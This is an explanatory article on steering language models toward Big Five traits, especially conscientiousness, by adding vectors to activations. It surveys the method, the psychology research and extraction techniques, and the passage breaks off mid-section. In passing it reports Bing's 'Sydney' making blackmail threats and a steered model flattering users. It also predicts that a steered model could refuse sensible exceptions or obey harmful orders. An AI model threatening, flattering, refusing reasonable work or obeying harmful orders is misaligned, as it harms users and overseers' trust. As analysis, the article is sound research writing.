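# Steering language model behaviour with personality traits such as conscientiousness

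## What does it mean to steer a language model with a personality trait?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. A researcher first finds a pattern in those numbers that goes with some quality of the text, such as a friendly tone, and then adds or subtracts that pattern as the model writes. Early work dealt with sentiment, topic and toxicity, and researchers have since moved on to personality traits from human psychology. Steering towards extraversion should make a model's answers read more like those of an outgoing person, and steering towards conscientiousness should make them read more like those of someone careful and dependable. It is harder to tell whether the model also does its work more carefully.

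### What a model computes as it writes

A language model works on text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one (either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) explains that the probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. The model produces an answer about its own character by the same repeated calculation it uses to produce a recipe or a piece of code.

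A language model turns the incoming text into probabilities by passing it through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of modest size. At each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation. The list has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, an older model used for some of the experiments in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). It starts as a code for the token, and each layer then computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. Because the layers add to the list instead of replacing it, researchers picture it as a stream flowing from the bottom of the model to the top, and they call it the residual stream.

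Each layer makes two additions, which Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write in essentially this form:

h̃ = h + Attention(h and the activations of earlier tokens)

h_next = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

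Attention lets a language model use only the current and earlier tokens when it processes each token. Jørgensen and Hansen illustrate this with the word "bar", which can mean a pub or a piece of metal. If two sentences both begin with "The bar" and only their endings show which meaning applies, the activation at "bar" is the same in both. Because later tokens attend to earlier ones, changing an activation early in a text can affect every token after it.

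### Adding a vector

Since the layers work by addition, a researcher can add something too. The whole operation is

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some chosen layer, and v is the steering vector, a list of numbers of the same length. The multiplier α is the steering strength. Its size sets how much of v is added, and its sign sets which way the activation moves. The next layer receives h′ instead of h. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change, so the effect stops when the researcher stops adding the vector and starts a new text.

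Turner and colleagues subtracted a model's activations for the word "Hate" from its activations for "Love", then added the resulting vector to the model's activations as it continued the phrase "I hate you because". Without the vector, the model produced an insult, but with it the model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The subtraction cancels much of what the two sets of activations have in common and leaves mostly the contrast in feeling. Researchers get personality vectors from similar contrasts on a larger scale, or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts.

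The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model stores many concepts as directions in the space of possible activations. Zhu and Zhu write an activation as a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present, plus a remainder. If conscientiousness has such a direction, v should point along it. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the hypothesis is somewhat contested, and a vector can change a model's output without being a clean measure of the concept it is named after.

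The arithmetic is easiest to see in a toy model whose activation has only two numbers. Suppose the text so far is "The form is long, so I will" and the next token can only be "check" or "skip". The first number is the score for "check" and the second is the score for "skip". If the activation is h = (1.0, 1.5), softmax gives "check" a probability of e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^1.5), or about 38%. Let v = (0.8, −0.6) be the direction for carefulness. A strength of +2 adds (1.6, −1.2) to h, and a strength of −2 subtracts the same amount.

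| Steering strength α | New activation h′ | Probability of "check" | Probability of "skip" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 1.5) | 38% | 62% |
| +2 | (2.6, 0.3) | 91% | 9% |
| −2 | (−0.6, 2.7) | 4% | 96% |

One vector therefore serves for both ends of the trait, at least in principle.

The toy example also shows why the strength must be chosen carefully. At α = 10, the added vector has a length of 10, while the original activation has a length of about 1.8. Almost any sentence would end up with nearly the same activation, because the added vector is so much larger than what the text contributed. In a real model, the result can be an incoherent answer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, a 2026 paper on predicting which steering attempts will succeed, cites several earlier findings that steering is fragile and highly sensitive to strength, and points out that one fixed strength often works badly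 for some inputs.

Side effects follow from the same geometry. Suppose that a second trait, say agreeableness, has the direction (1, 0) in the toy model. Steering towards carefulness with α = +2 then also raises the amount of agreeableness from 1.0 to 2.6. The amount of a trait stays the same only if its direction is at right angles to v, as (0.6, 0.8) is. Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes the target trait and leaves the others alone, and the equation does not guarantee it.

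The toy example is misleading because its probabilities come directly from the steered activation, whereas in a real model many more layers usually follow the point of intervention. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) states that a fixed vector's effect depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows. Researchers therefore can't tell what a personality vector will do by inspecting its entries, and have to run the model to find out.

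Steering methods also differ in where in the text they add the vector. Many add it at every token the model generates. Zhu and Zhu study a version that adds it only over a short span, sometimes a single token, starting at the end of the prompt. This can still affect later tokens, because attention carries the altered activation forward and the first few words shape the ones that follow.

### Two other ways to give a model a personality

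The easiest alternative is a persona prompt, an instruction to behave like a person with a given trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) uses the typical form, "You are" followed by a description of the persona. The model processes this prompt through attention, like any other text.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour. This changes the weights, so the new tendency persists without any instruction or added vector. It also needs more resources than the other methods. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) points to the computation it takes and the amount of human-labelled data it usually needs.

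Steering changes neither the user's text nor the model's weights. This makes it useful for experiments as well as for control, because a researcher can run the same model on the same question with and without the vector v and attribute any consistent difference to v. A prompt does not isolate a direction like this. However, Heyman and Vandeputte observe that a prompt also changes activations, and they treat the difference between a model's activations with and without the prompt as a kind of steering that the model performs on itself. Some researchers use "steering" for prompting in general, while the stricter sense covers only adding vectors to activations.

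### The Big Five, and conscientiousness in particular

In psychology a trait is a characteristic pattern of thoughts, feelings and behaviour. It has to show some consistency: Noba's *Personality Traits*, a chapter from an introductory psychology textbook, gives the example of people who are talkative at home and tend to be talkative at work as well, and who at 40 are still much as they were at 30. Traits are matters of degree, and most people score somewhere in the middle. The most widely used system, the Big Five, has these broad traits:

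- Openness is the tendency to appreciate new ideas, art, values and experiences.
- Conscientiousness is the tendency to be careful, hardworking, punctual and respectful of rules.
- Extraversion is the tendency to be talkative and sociable and to take the lead.
- Agreeableness is the tendency to get along and go along with other people.
- Neuroticism is the tendency to feel worry, anger and sadness often.

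A person's score on one of them says little about the others.

Roberts and Hill's *The sourdough model of conscientiousness* describes conscientiousness as a family of related tendencies to be self-controlled, responsible to others, hard-working, orderly and rule-abiding. Conscientious people do what they said they would do, plan, keep at dull tasks, think before they act and follow rules even when breaking them would be easier. People low in the trait prefer to act spontaneously and may be careless or unreliable. Psychologists divide the trait into facets, such as dutifulness and orderliness.

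The definition of conscientiousness includes two tendencies that can conflict. *Personality Construct Definitions* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) quotes an older formulation in which conscientious people both pursue goals and follow norms and rules. The two usually go together, but a clerk who will miss a deadline unless he skips a required check must give up one, and the word "conscientious" does not specify which. A model working on a task can face the same conflict, so greater persistence would not by itself mean that it follows rules more closely.

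It would not be surprising if language models had a direction for conscientiousness in some sense. The Big Five began with words from the dictionary. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed almost 18,000 words that describe people, and later researchers used statistics to find which descriptions go together. The system is therefore largely a summary of how people talk about one another, and language models are trained on an enormous amount of such talk. To predict novels, references and reviews well, a model almost has to distinguish careful people from careless ones. But a model that has learned this distinction won't necessarily check its own work.

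### Why it matters whether behaviour changes

Developers already try to give their models a good character, but they lack precise tools for it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which reports research on trait directions, calls shaping a model's character "more of an art than a science". One of its examples of what can go wrong is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 began calling itself Sydney and produced declarations of love and threats of blackmail.

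Conscientiousness is an attractive trait to steer because developers can't write a rule for every situation. The developer of a model that pays a company's invoices can tell it never to pay the same invoice twice, to compare the supplier's name with the contract and to ask before making any payment above a certain sum, but sooner or later an invoice will arrive that none of these instructions covers. If a trait direction governs behaviour, the developer could increase the model's conscientiousness to make it more careful or dutiful in unforeseen cases too.

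If the direction changes only how the model describes itself, the same step could do harm. The steered model would agree that it is attentive to detail and score well on a personality test, but it would still pay the invoice twice. A developer who trusted the score might cut back on the checks that would have caught the mistake.

Steering could change a model's questionnaire answers without changing how it carries out tasks. A questionnaire item takes a few tokens to answer and its wording is close to the vocabulary of the trait, so a vector that only makes conscientious-sounding words more likely may be enough to change the answer. Paying an invoice correctly takes many steps, most of which involve no personality words, so the vector would have to change what the model looks up, compares and leaves undone. In a middle case, a steered model picks the responsible option when a test describes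 a situation but does not act on it when the situation arises.

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (January 2026), Zhang, Wang and Su of Peking University reported that steering one small model towards conscientiousness strengthened goal maintenance and norm-following. This claim covers more than a personality score, so it needs a different kind of evidence. The same three researchers acknowledge in *From Representations to Behaviors* (July 2026) that broader social behaviour requires evidence separate from inventory scores.

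## What does conscientiousness predict in people?

Zhang and colleagues judge their steered model partly by whether its behaviour changes as psychologists would expect a person's to. This standard is fairly clear for conscientiousness, because psychologists have studied the trait in workplaces for about a century. Conscientious people do somewhat better in most jobs and break fewer rules at work. But these links are weaker than the word "predict" suggests, and parts of the trait can have opposing effects.

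### The parts of the trait

The NEO-PI-R, a 240-item questionnaire and the most widely used measure of the Big Five, divides conscientiousness into six facets. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae chose the facets from a review of the literature, which did not show how the six group together. *Between Facets and Domains* (DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson, 2007) looked for groups in the answers of 481 adults from Oregon to the NEO-PI-R and a second questionnaire, which divides conscientiousness into nine facets. Factor analysis, a method for finding which scores rise and fall together, gave two groups, named industriousness and orderliness. The paper calls such groups aspects, a level between the broad trait and its facets. The table gives each NEO-PI-R facet's loading on the two aspects, which is roughly its correlation with them.

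| Facet | What high scorers tend to do | Industriousness | Orderliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-discipline | Start dull tasks and finish them | .83 | .55 |
| Competence | Feel capable and well prepared | .75 | .34 |
| Achievement striving | Set high goals and work hard for them | .65 | .42 |
| Dutifulness | Keep promises and stick to principles | .63 | .50 |
| Order | Keep things tidy and work methodically | .61 | .79 |
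| Deliberation | Think before acting | .55 | .43 |

"Finish what I start" is a typical questionnaire item for industriousness, and "Follow a schedule" is one for orderliness. The two aspects correlate strongly, at .64. The correlation is only about .39 on the short scales that DeYoung and colleagues then built to tell them apart, so many hard-working people are untidy.

In 1991, Costa and McCrae, with David Dye, had divided the trait differently. They saw a proactive side, made up of the need to achieve and commitment to work, and an inhibitive side, made up of moral scruple and caution. The inhibitive facets, dutifulness and deliberation, both load more strongly on industriousness than on orderliness, so the two divisions don't match. Some psychologists nevertheless put both facets under orderliness. *Testing Relations of Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence and the Incremental Predictive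 Validity*, a study of career success among German and Swiss workers, describes a meta-analysis by Timothy Judge and colleagues that did this. A result reported for orderliness may therefore be about tidiness in one paper and about duty in another.

Some of what people mean by following rules is not part of conscientiousness. In DeYoung and colleagues' scales, "See that rules are observed" belongs to orderliness, but "Respect authority" belongs to politeness, which is an aspect of agreeableness. They also discuss an earlier analysis that found separate factors for traditionalism and responsibility within conscientiousness. They think both are blends of several traits, and that responsibility, which in that analysis meant enjoying cooperation and being of service, reflects agreeableness at least as much as conscientiousness. This matters for any test of a steered model because a conscientiousness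 vector is supposed to increase responsibility, among other things.

The drive to achieve can also conflict with restraint, as when a clerk can meet a deadline only by skipping a required check. Liu and colleagues (2022) study a related case, pro-social rule-breaking, in which an employee breaks a company rule to help the company or the people it deals with, for example by giving a loyal customer a refund without the required receipt. They argue that researchers should separate the narrower dimensions of conscientiousness when studying such dilemmas. A milder version of the conflict appears in careers. According to *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes*, ambition helps people move up, while dutifulness and deliberation may incline them to stay where they are.

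### How strong the links are

For about 25 years before 1991, most psychologists who studied work doubted that personality tests were much use in hiring. *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance* (Barrick and Mount, 1991) did a lot to change that. It was a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, and it covered professionals, police, managers, salespeople and skilled or semi-skilled workers. Conscientiousness was the only one of the five traits consistently related to job proficiency, training success and personnel data in every group. Extraversion, for example, predicted all three only for managers and salespeople.

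Later reviews estimated the strength of this relationship using correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2021) combines 54 meta-analyses with more than 550,000 participants and gives a correlation of .19 for conscientiousness, compared with around .10 in size for the other four traits. In *A century of research on conscientiousness at work*, Wilmot and Ones (2019) looked at 175 work-related variables and found that conscientiousness went with the desirable outcome for 98% of them. The average correlation was .20, with a standard deviation of .13. They listed motivation to reach goals as the first theme that the strongest of these links shared, along with others such as perseverance and responsibility for shared goals.

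The link with rule-breaking is stronger. Psychologists use "workplace deviance" for voluntary acts that break an organisation's important norms and harm it or its members, such as stealing, turning up late or insulting a colleague. *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (Pletzer, Bentvelzen and colleagues, 2019) found that conscientiousness and agreeableness were the two best predictors among the Big Five. *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues, 2026) quotes the correlations from that meta-analysis as −.37 for conscientiousness and −.36 for agreeableness. Honesty-humility, a sixth trait that the rival HEXACO model adds to the usual five, predicts deviance better than either. The six HEXACO traits explained 32% of the variation in deviance, compared with 19% for the Big Five.

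The narrower facets help to explain the link between conscientiousness and workplace deviance. A follow-up by Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues (2020), *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model*, reports how strongly each of the model's four conscientiousness facets correlates with deviance: −.38 for prudence, −.36 for diligence, −.31 for organisation and −.22 for perfectionism. Diligence was related more to offences against the employer (−.45) than to offences against colleagues (−.29), which would make sense if much deviance is simply not working when one should be. The best single predictor was fairness, the tendency to avoid cheating (−.52), which is a facet of honesty-humility. *Criterion validity of the 10 personality aspects for performance in South Africa* found a similar pattern in about 200 people, with counterproductive behaviour correlating −.22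 with industriousness and only −.08 with orderliness.

Much of this research relies on people to describe their own personality and report their own misdeeds, a weakness it shares with research on language models. In the 2020 meta-analysis, the correlations were notably stronger when people answered questionnaires about both on the same occasion. In *What do conscientious people do?* (2010), Joshua Jackson and colleagues objected that trait questionnaires mix behaviour with thoughts and feelings. They wrote one that covers only behaviour and checked it against daily diaries in which people counted what they had done. The behaviours grouped together in much the same way as the items in ordinary trait questionnaires. Conscientiousness in people is therefore more than a style of self-description, though the diaries were still the participants' own accounts.

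### One person on one occasion

Suppose conscientiousness and job performance both follow a bell curve and correlate at r = .20. The chance that the more conscientious of two randomly chosen workers is also the better performer is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which comes to 56%, against 50% for a coin toss. With r = .37, the size of the link with deviance, it is 62%. A worker who is more conscientious than 84% of colleagues would on average perform better than about 58% of them, and individual workers would fall far to either side of that.

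Even these figures slightly overstate the measured correlations, because meta-analysts usually increase the size of correlations to correct for imprecise questionnaires. In the 2020 study of deviance, the correlation for conscientiousness was −.33 before the adjustment and −.39 after it.

Job performance is also an average over months, and a single day tells much less. If a trait correlates r₁ with behaviour on one day, and behaviour on any two days correlates c, then its correlation with the average of n days is

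rₙ = r₁√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

Take c = .10 as an example. A correlation of .20 with the average of 50 days then corresponds to only about .07 with any one day, and the coin improves from 50% to 52%. School results fit this picture. *Academic Self-Concept Wins the Race* cites a study in which conscientiousness correlated .28 with grades, which reflect a long stretch of work, and .13 with standardised tests, which pupils take on one occasion. (Teachers may also give better grades to pupils who behave well.)

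All of these numbers compare different people. They don't estimate how much one person's work would improve if that person became more conscientious, which is the kind of change steering tries to make in a model. Researchers can also choose the steering strength freely, so there is no reason to expect the effect to be the same size as in people. But the pattern of which tasks improve, and in what order, might carry over from people to models.

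### When more is not better

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Le, Oh and colleagues, 2011) found in two samples that higher conscientiousness went with better job performance only up to a certain level. That level was lower in simple jobs.

Wilmot and Ones found that conscientiousness is less beneficial in very complex jobs. Walton College's *How Personality and Occupation Interact*, which describes a later study by the same pair, reports that personality predicts performance best in moderately complex jobs. The South African study quotes Wilmot and Ones's estimates for professional jobs, where openness (.20) predicted performance more strongly than conscientiousness (.14).

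Order in particular can be a handicap. The study of German and Swiss workers cites a meta-analysis which found that order correlated with better performance among skilled and semi-skilled workers but worse performance among managers. Managers often have to change their plans, and a strong need for method may make them rigid, but the correlation alone can't show that this is the reason.

Perfectionism is another drawback. DeYoung and colleagues found that orderliness on its own has almost no relation to neuroticism, but that among equally industrious people, the more orderly ones tend to be more neurotic (partial correlations of .24 and .20 in two samples). They point out that orderliness includes wanting everything to be "just right", and that perfectionism is associated with anxiety and depression. *Same Involvement, Different Reasons* also links self-discipline, reliability and orderliness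 to workaholism. However, *Big five model personality traits and job burnout*, a systematic review, found that more conscientious people had less burnout in most studies (correlations from −.12 to about −.36), though one study linked the trait to more emotional exhaustion.

The most worrying drawback is that conscientious people may be more willing to obey harmful orders. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and many went on to the end. Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, used a French version staged as a television game show, with a presenter giving the orders. Eight months later they telephoned 66 of the contestants and gave them a short Big Five questionnaire, presented as part of an opinion poll. The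 more conscientious and the more agreeable contestants had been willing to give stronger shocks. The sample was small and personality was measured only afterwards, so the result needs more support. Still, it's plausible that the habits that keep a person from stealing from an employer also make it harder to refuse a presenter who insists that the game must continue.

### What would it mean to turn the trait up?

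Psychologists disagree about what a trait is, and the disagreement bears directly on steering.

Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that behaviour depends much more on the situation than trait theories allow. He noted that a person's behaviour in one situation seldom correlates more than about .30 with their behaviour in another. One of his main sources of evidence was a 1920s study in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. Children who cheated in one setting were often honest in another. In later work, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that people are consistent in "if–then" patterns. For example, a man might be meticulous if a customer is waiting and careless if he is alone. If that is right, conscientiousness may not be a single trait that steering can raise or lower in every situation. A vector built from office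 scenes might make a model more careful in those scenes but leave its code as sloppy as before.

Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that acts that look different can express the same tendency, and Zhang and colleagues build on this idea. An agreeable person, for example, may comfort someone in one situation and compromise in another. On this view, a low correlation between two acts doesn't rule out the trait, but researchers have to look for the trait across many situations, as they would with a steered model.

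William Fleeson's 2001 account allows for both variable behaviour and stable traits. He had people record how they were behaving several times a day. Over a couple of weeks, the typical person acted at nearly every level of every trait, sometimes conscientious and sometimes careless, yet each person's average was extremely stable. For Fleeson, a trait is the whole distribution of these momentary states, and a highly conscientious person's distribution is centred at a higher level. Increasing a model's conscientiousness would then mean shifting its distribution, and even a well-steered model would sometimes be careless. A handful of sample answers therefore could not show whether steering had worked. Fleeson's view also suggests that adding a vector puts the model into a conscientious state for as long as the researcher keeps adding it, which can be useful without amounting to a trait.

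Colin DeYoung's cybernetic theory (2015) is the most demanding of these accounts. He treats a person as a goal-directed system that compares its situation with its aims and corrects course, and traits as settings of the mechanisms involved. Conscientiousness is the setting that protects long-term goals from distraction. Industriousness does this by prioritising distant goals over immediate ones, and orderliness by following rules, whether one's own or other people's. To raise a model's conscientiousness, a researcher would therefore have to change whatever protects its long-term goals. A steering vector that only made careful-sounding words more likely would not do this. The theory also implies that the effect should be hard to see when a task gives the model no goal to be distracted from, as with a one-line multiple-choice question. Because DeYoung separates the trait from a person's particular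 goals, raising it would help with bad goals as much as good ones.

### Predictions for a steered model

There is so much research on conscientiousness that almost any pattern of results in a model will match some human finding, so Zhang and colleagues' comparison with human research is more convincing if the predictions are written down before the results are known. Their test of social behaviour, SocialEval, scores abilities taken from the BESSI, an inventory of human social and emotional skills. Some of the predictions below therefore apply to it directly, but others need longer tasks.

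1. **Goal, rule and responsibility tasks should gain more than creative or social ones.** Steering downwards should hurt the same three. Responsibility is the least certain of them, because in people it owes so much to agreeableness. If every ability improves by a similar amount, the vector has probably made the model better at taking tests in general.

2. **Long tasks should show a larger effect than short ones.** This follows from the difference between grades and standardised tests, and from DeYoung's theory. A vector that changes questionnaire answers a great deal and a twenty-step task hardly at all would look more like a change in self-description.

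3. **The gains should level off as the steering strength rises.** This should happen while the answers are still coherent, so that it isn't just the breakdown that any oversized vector causes. Past that point the model should become rigid, for instance by checking the same figure repeatedly or refusing a sensible exception, and simple tasks should get there first.

4. **Agreeableness should improve rule-following about as much as conscientiousness does.** Neuroticism should make it worse, since it goes with more deviance in people, and extraversion and openness should have little effect. This prediction needs vectors for all five traits, tested on the same tasks.

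5. **The model should become more willing to carry out a harmful order from someone in authority.** A developer would want to know about this one before using such a vector. It rests largely on 66 people and a fake game show, though, so it is also the prediction whose failure would count least against the comparison with people.

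## How is a conscientiousness direction found inside a model?

To test these predictions, researchers need a vector for conscientiousness, which they have to derive from example texts. A vector that distinguishes conscientious texts from others can help to recognise them, but adding it to the model's activations may not change what the model writes. Some of the methods below check this much more carefully than others.

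### Subtracting averages

Most work on trait directions starts from the mean-difference vector:

v = μ_high − μ_low

The direction is μ_high − μ_low, where μ_high is the average activation at a chosen layer over texts that show the trait, and μ_low is the average over texts that show its opposite. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses this subtraction in its method, CAA. Turner and colleagues had earlier used a single pair of words, such as "Love" and "Hate". CAA averages over hundreds of pairs, which removes much of the noise from any single pair.

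Both halves of a CAA pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters. For conscientiousness, the question might be whether to check an invoice before paying it, with (A) for checking and (B) for paying at once. The researcher records the activation at the letter in each half and subtracts one from the other. This cancels the effect of the shared question but not the difference between the letters, so the careful answer should be A in about half of the questions to average that difference out. To steer the model, CAA adds the vector v at every token after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, but not on the Big Five.

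Anthropic's persona vectors come from the same subtraction, but a program generates the prompts from a trait's name and a plain-language description. The prompts bring out opposite behaviours in the model, and v is the difference between its activations in responses that show the trait and in responses that don't. The contrast therefore comes from the model's whole answers instead of single letters. The researchers then added each vector to test whether it produced the behaviour, and the sycophancy vector did make the model flatter its users. They concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with smaller experiments on traits such as politeness and apathy. They did not test conscientiousness, though in principle the program needs only a definition of the trait.

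A mean difference contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. Suppose the careful texts also happen to be more formal. Then

v = (carefulness part) + (formality part)

and steering with v makes the model more formal as well as more careful. More texts of the same kind won't help, because the formality isn't random noise. Zhang and colleagues object to mean-difference vectors partly for this reason: they can pick up the wording and grammar of the texts they came from. The risk with conscientiousness is a vector that carries mostly careful-sounding style.

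### Fitting a line to trait scores

Sorting texts into two groups also ignores the difference between someone slightly careless and someone very careless. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) uses scores instead. Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire in the role of each of 406 fictional characters, including Huckleberry Finn and Hermione Granger, and briefly explain each answer. Ten of the items, such as "I am always prepared" and "I shirk my duties", concern conscientiousness. The answers gave each character a score, and the explanations served as a description. Frising and Balcells then put each description into a prompt, added one of ten everyday questions, such as what the primary colours are, and recorded the activations.

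For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression:

s = w · a + b + error

Here s is the trait score, a is the average activation of the characters with that score, and w is the trait direction, a list of weights with one for each number in the activation. The product w · a multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results.

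These directions worked well as detectors. They cleanly separated adjectives that psychologists associate with the high end of a trait from adjectives for the low end, most clearly in the middle and late layers. They worked poorly as steering vectors. In a test of extraversion, they changed which statements the model picked from a list but hardly affected its free answers, and a character description in the prompt cancelled even the effect on its picks. Steering strengths above 0.4 produced gibberish.

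One possible reason is that the regression has too few points to determine w. Ten items scored from 1 to 5 allow at most 41 different totals, so the regression for a trait has at most 41 points to fit, while an activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 entries. Infinitely many choices of w therefore fit the data perfectly, and the model may not use the one that the regression returns.

Regression also aims at something other than the average shift. In the simple case of two groups, and with enough data, it gives a direction proportional to

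Σ⁻¹(μ_high − μ_low)

where Σ records how much the activations vary and which entries vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to entries that hardly vary, because even a small difference in them is informative. This is good for prediction, but adding the result to an activation can push it somewhere that conscientious text never takes it.

### How large is one unit of strength?

How far steering moves an activation depends on the length of v as well as the strength α. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) scales its mean-difference vectors to length 1 and uses strengths from 4 to 12. But the typical size of an activation varies between layers and between models, so a strength of 4 may overwhelm the activations in one layer and have no noticeable effect in another. A researcher who tests a range of strengths in these units may stop long before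 steering begins to work.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, take the unit from the data. They use 500 short first-person statements that express a trait and 500 that express its opposite, all written by a language model. They place each statement in the target model's mouth, as its answer to "Tell me about yourself", and average the activations. Their best-performing vector is half the mean difference:

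v = (μ_high − μ_low) / 2

The midpoint between the two groups is (μ_high + μ_low) / 2. Starting from there, a strength of 1 therefore reaches the centre of the high group, and −1 reaches the centre of the low group. Blas and colleagues call the distance from the midpoint to either centre a centroid unit, where "centroid" means the centre of a group.

Suppose the two centres lie 4 apart in one layer and 400 apart in another, so the centroid unit is 2 in the first layer and 200 in the second. A sweep from 0.5 to 10 with a vector of length 1 covers 0.25 to 5 centroid units in the first layer, which is probably a useful range. In the second, it reaches only 0.05 of a unit. The researcher would conclude that the second layer doesn't respond, even though the sweep had barely moved the activation. Blas and colleagues mention best settings that could lie 10,000 or even 60,000 raw units out.

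In their own sweep, they set no fixed upper limit on α and raise it in whole steps until the writing breaks down, using a small classifier to score fluency. The sweep stops if average fluency falls below 95% of its unsteered level, if more than 5% of the answers fall below 90% of that level, or if the model gives identical answers three steps in a row. They repeat this for every layer of 14 models. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the best setting for raising openness was an α of 8 in layer 26.

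Calibration also affects how to interpret Zhang and colleagues' comparison of their method with CAA. They ran CAA only at strengths of +2 and −2, which they took from the original CAA study of a different model, Llama 2. CAA's vector is the full distance between the group centres, so a strength of 2 equals four centroid units. They also added the vector at whichever layer their own method had picked for the trait. If CAA does badly in this comparison, these settings may be the reason.

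### Neurons and attention heads

Some researchers steer smaller parts of the model than the residual stream. *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces NPTI, which steers neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. NPTI has the model answer questions as a person high in a trait and then as a person low in it, and counts how often each neuron is active in each role. It selects neurons whose two frequencies differ by more than ten percentage points, which gave about 20,000 neurons in Llama 3 8B. To raise the trait, NPTI increases the activity of the high-trait neurons, especially those with the largest gaps, and switches the low-trait neurons off. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and Zhang, 2024) introduces PAS, which steers attention heads, the separate units that make up attention. PAS trains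 a small classifier on each head to distinguish agreement with questionnaire statements from disagreement, then shifts the most accurate heads along their classifiers' directions. PAS aims to imitate a particular person's answers rather than to raise one trait.

### Which layer?

Panickssery and colleagues tried steering at every layer. In the smaller of their two main models, which has 32 layers, steering worked best around layer 13, and in the larger it usually worked best at layer 14 or 15. Texts for and against a behaviour began to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the layers. Blas and colleagues also got their strongest effects on open-ended answers in the middle layers, but found no clear pattern for questionnaire answers. The middle is a plausible place to steer because early layers have not yet put together the meaning of a sentence, and little computation remains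 after a late layer to act on a change made there.

Other results fit this pattern less well. The neurons that Deng and colleagues selected lie mainly in the deeper layers. Frising and Balcells found no systematic difference between layers and added their vector to all of them at once.

Bhandari and colleagues argue against choosing a middle layer in advance, because models differ in depth and traits differ in which layers respond. They give the model neutral prompts, add a tiny amount of the trait vector at one layer at a time, and measure how much the next-token probabilities change and how often the most likely token changes. The most responsive layer becomes the default for that trait. For each new prompt, they also find the layer that responds most to that prompt and steer both layers, with weights of 0.8 for the default and 0.2 for the other. In their tests, this combination separated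 high from low steering better than either layer did alone. However, the method selects layers by the size of the change in output, whether or not the change is related to the trait, so they need a separate check with labelled prompts to confirm that steering upward makes the model more conscientious.

### Searching a dictionary of features

Zhang and colleagues do not build a direction out of their texts. They use the texts to choose one from a ready-made dictionary, a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE rewrites an activation h as a much longer list f, and then tries to recover h from it:

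f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc, W_dec and the two b terms are learned in training, and σ sets negative values to zero. Training penalises both the difference between ĥ and h and the total size of the entries in f, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with a few active entries. Each entry is a feature, and column i of W_dec, written dᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the residual stream. Ideally, carefulness and formality would get separate features, whereas a mean difference would blend them. Zhang and colleagues used published SAEs that cover all 32 layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

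The researchers began with 100 kinds of everyday situation. A large language model, Qwen3-235B, selected situations that could reveal each trait, and three experts decided which facet each situation fitted best. Qwen then wrote pairs of sentences with the same opening and opposite reactions. One pair for dutifulness opens with a boss counting on the speaker to finish a project by the end of the day. The high-dutifulness version continues, "I meticulously organize my tasks to fulfill the deadline as agreed", while in the low version the speaker procrastinates. There are 500 pairs for each trait, spread evenly over its six facets.

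The next step is counting. A feature counts as active on a sentence if its value is above zero at any token. If N_high and N_low are the numbers of high and low sentences on which it is active, the feature becomes a candidate when

|N_high − N_low| ≥ 80 and max(N_high, N_low) / 500 ≥ 0.2

Each facet has about 83 pairs of sentences. A feature that responded only to tidiness could be active on all 83 high sentences about order and no low ones, which would clear the threshold of 80. The second condition would reject this feature because it requires at least 100 active sentences in one of the two sets. It would still accept a feature that responded to tidiness and to a handful of other sentences.

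The researchers then steer the model with each candidate:

h′ = h + α φᵢ dᵢ

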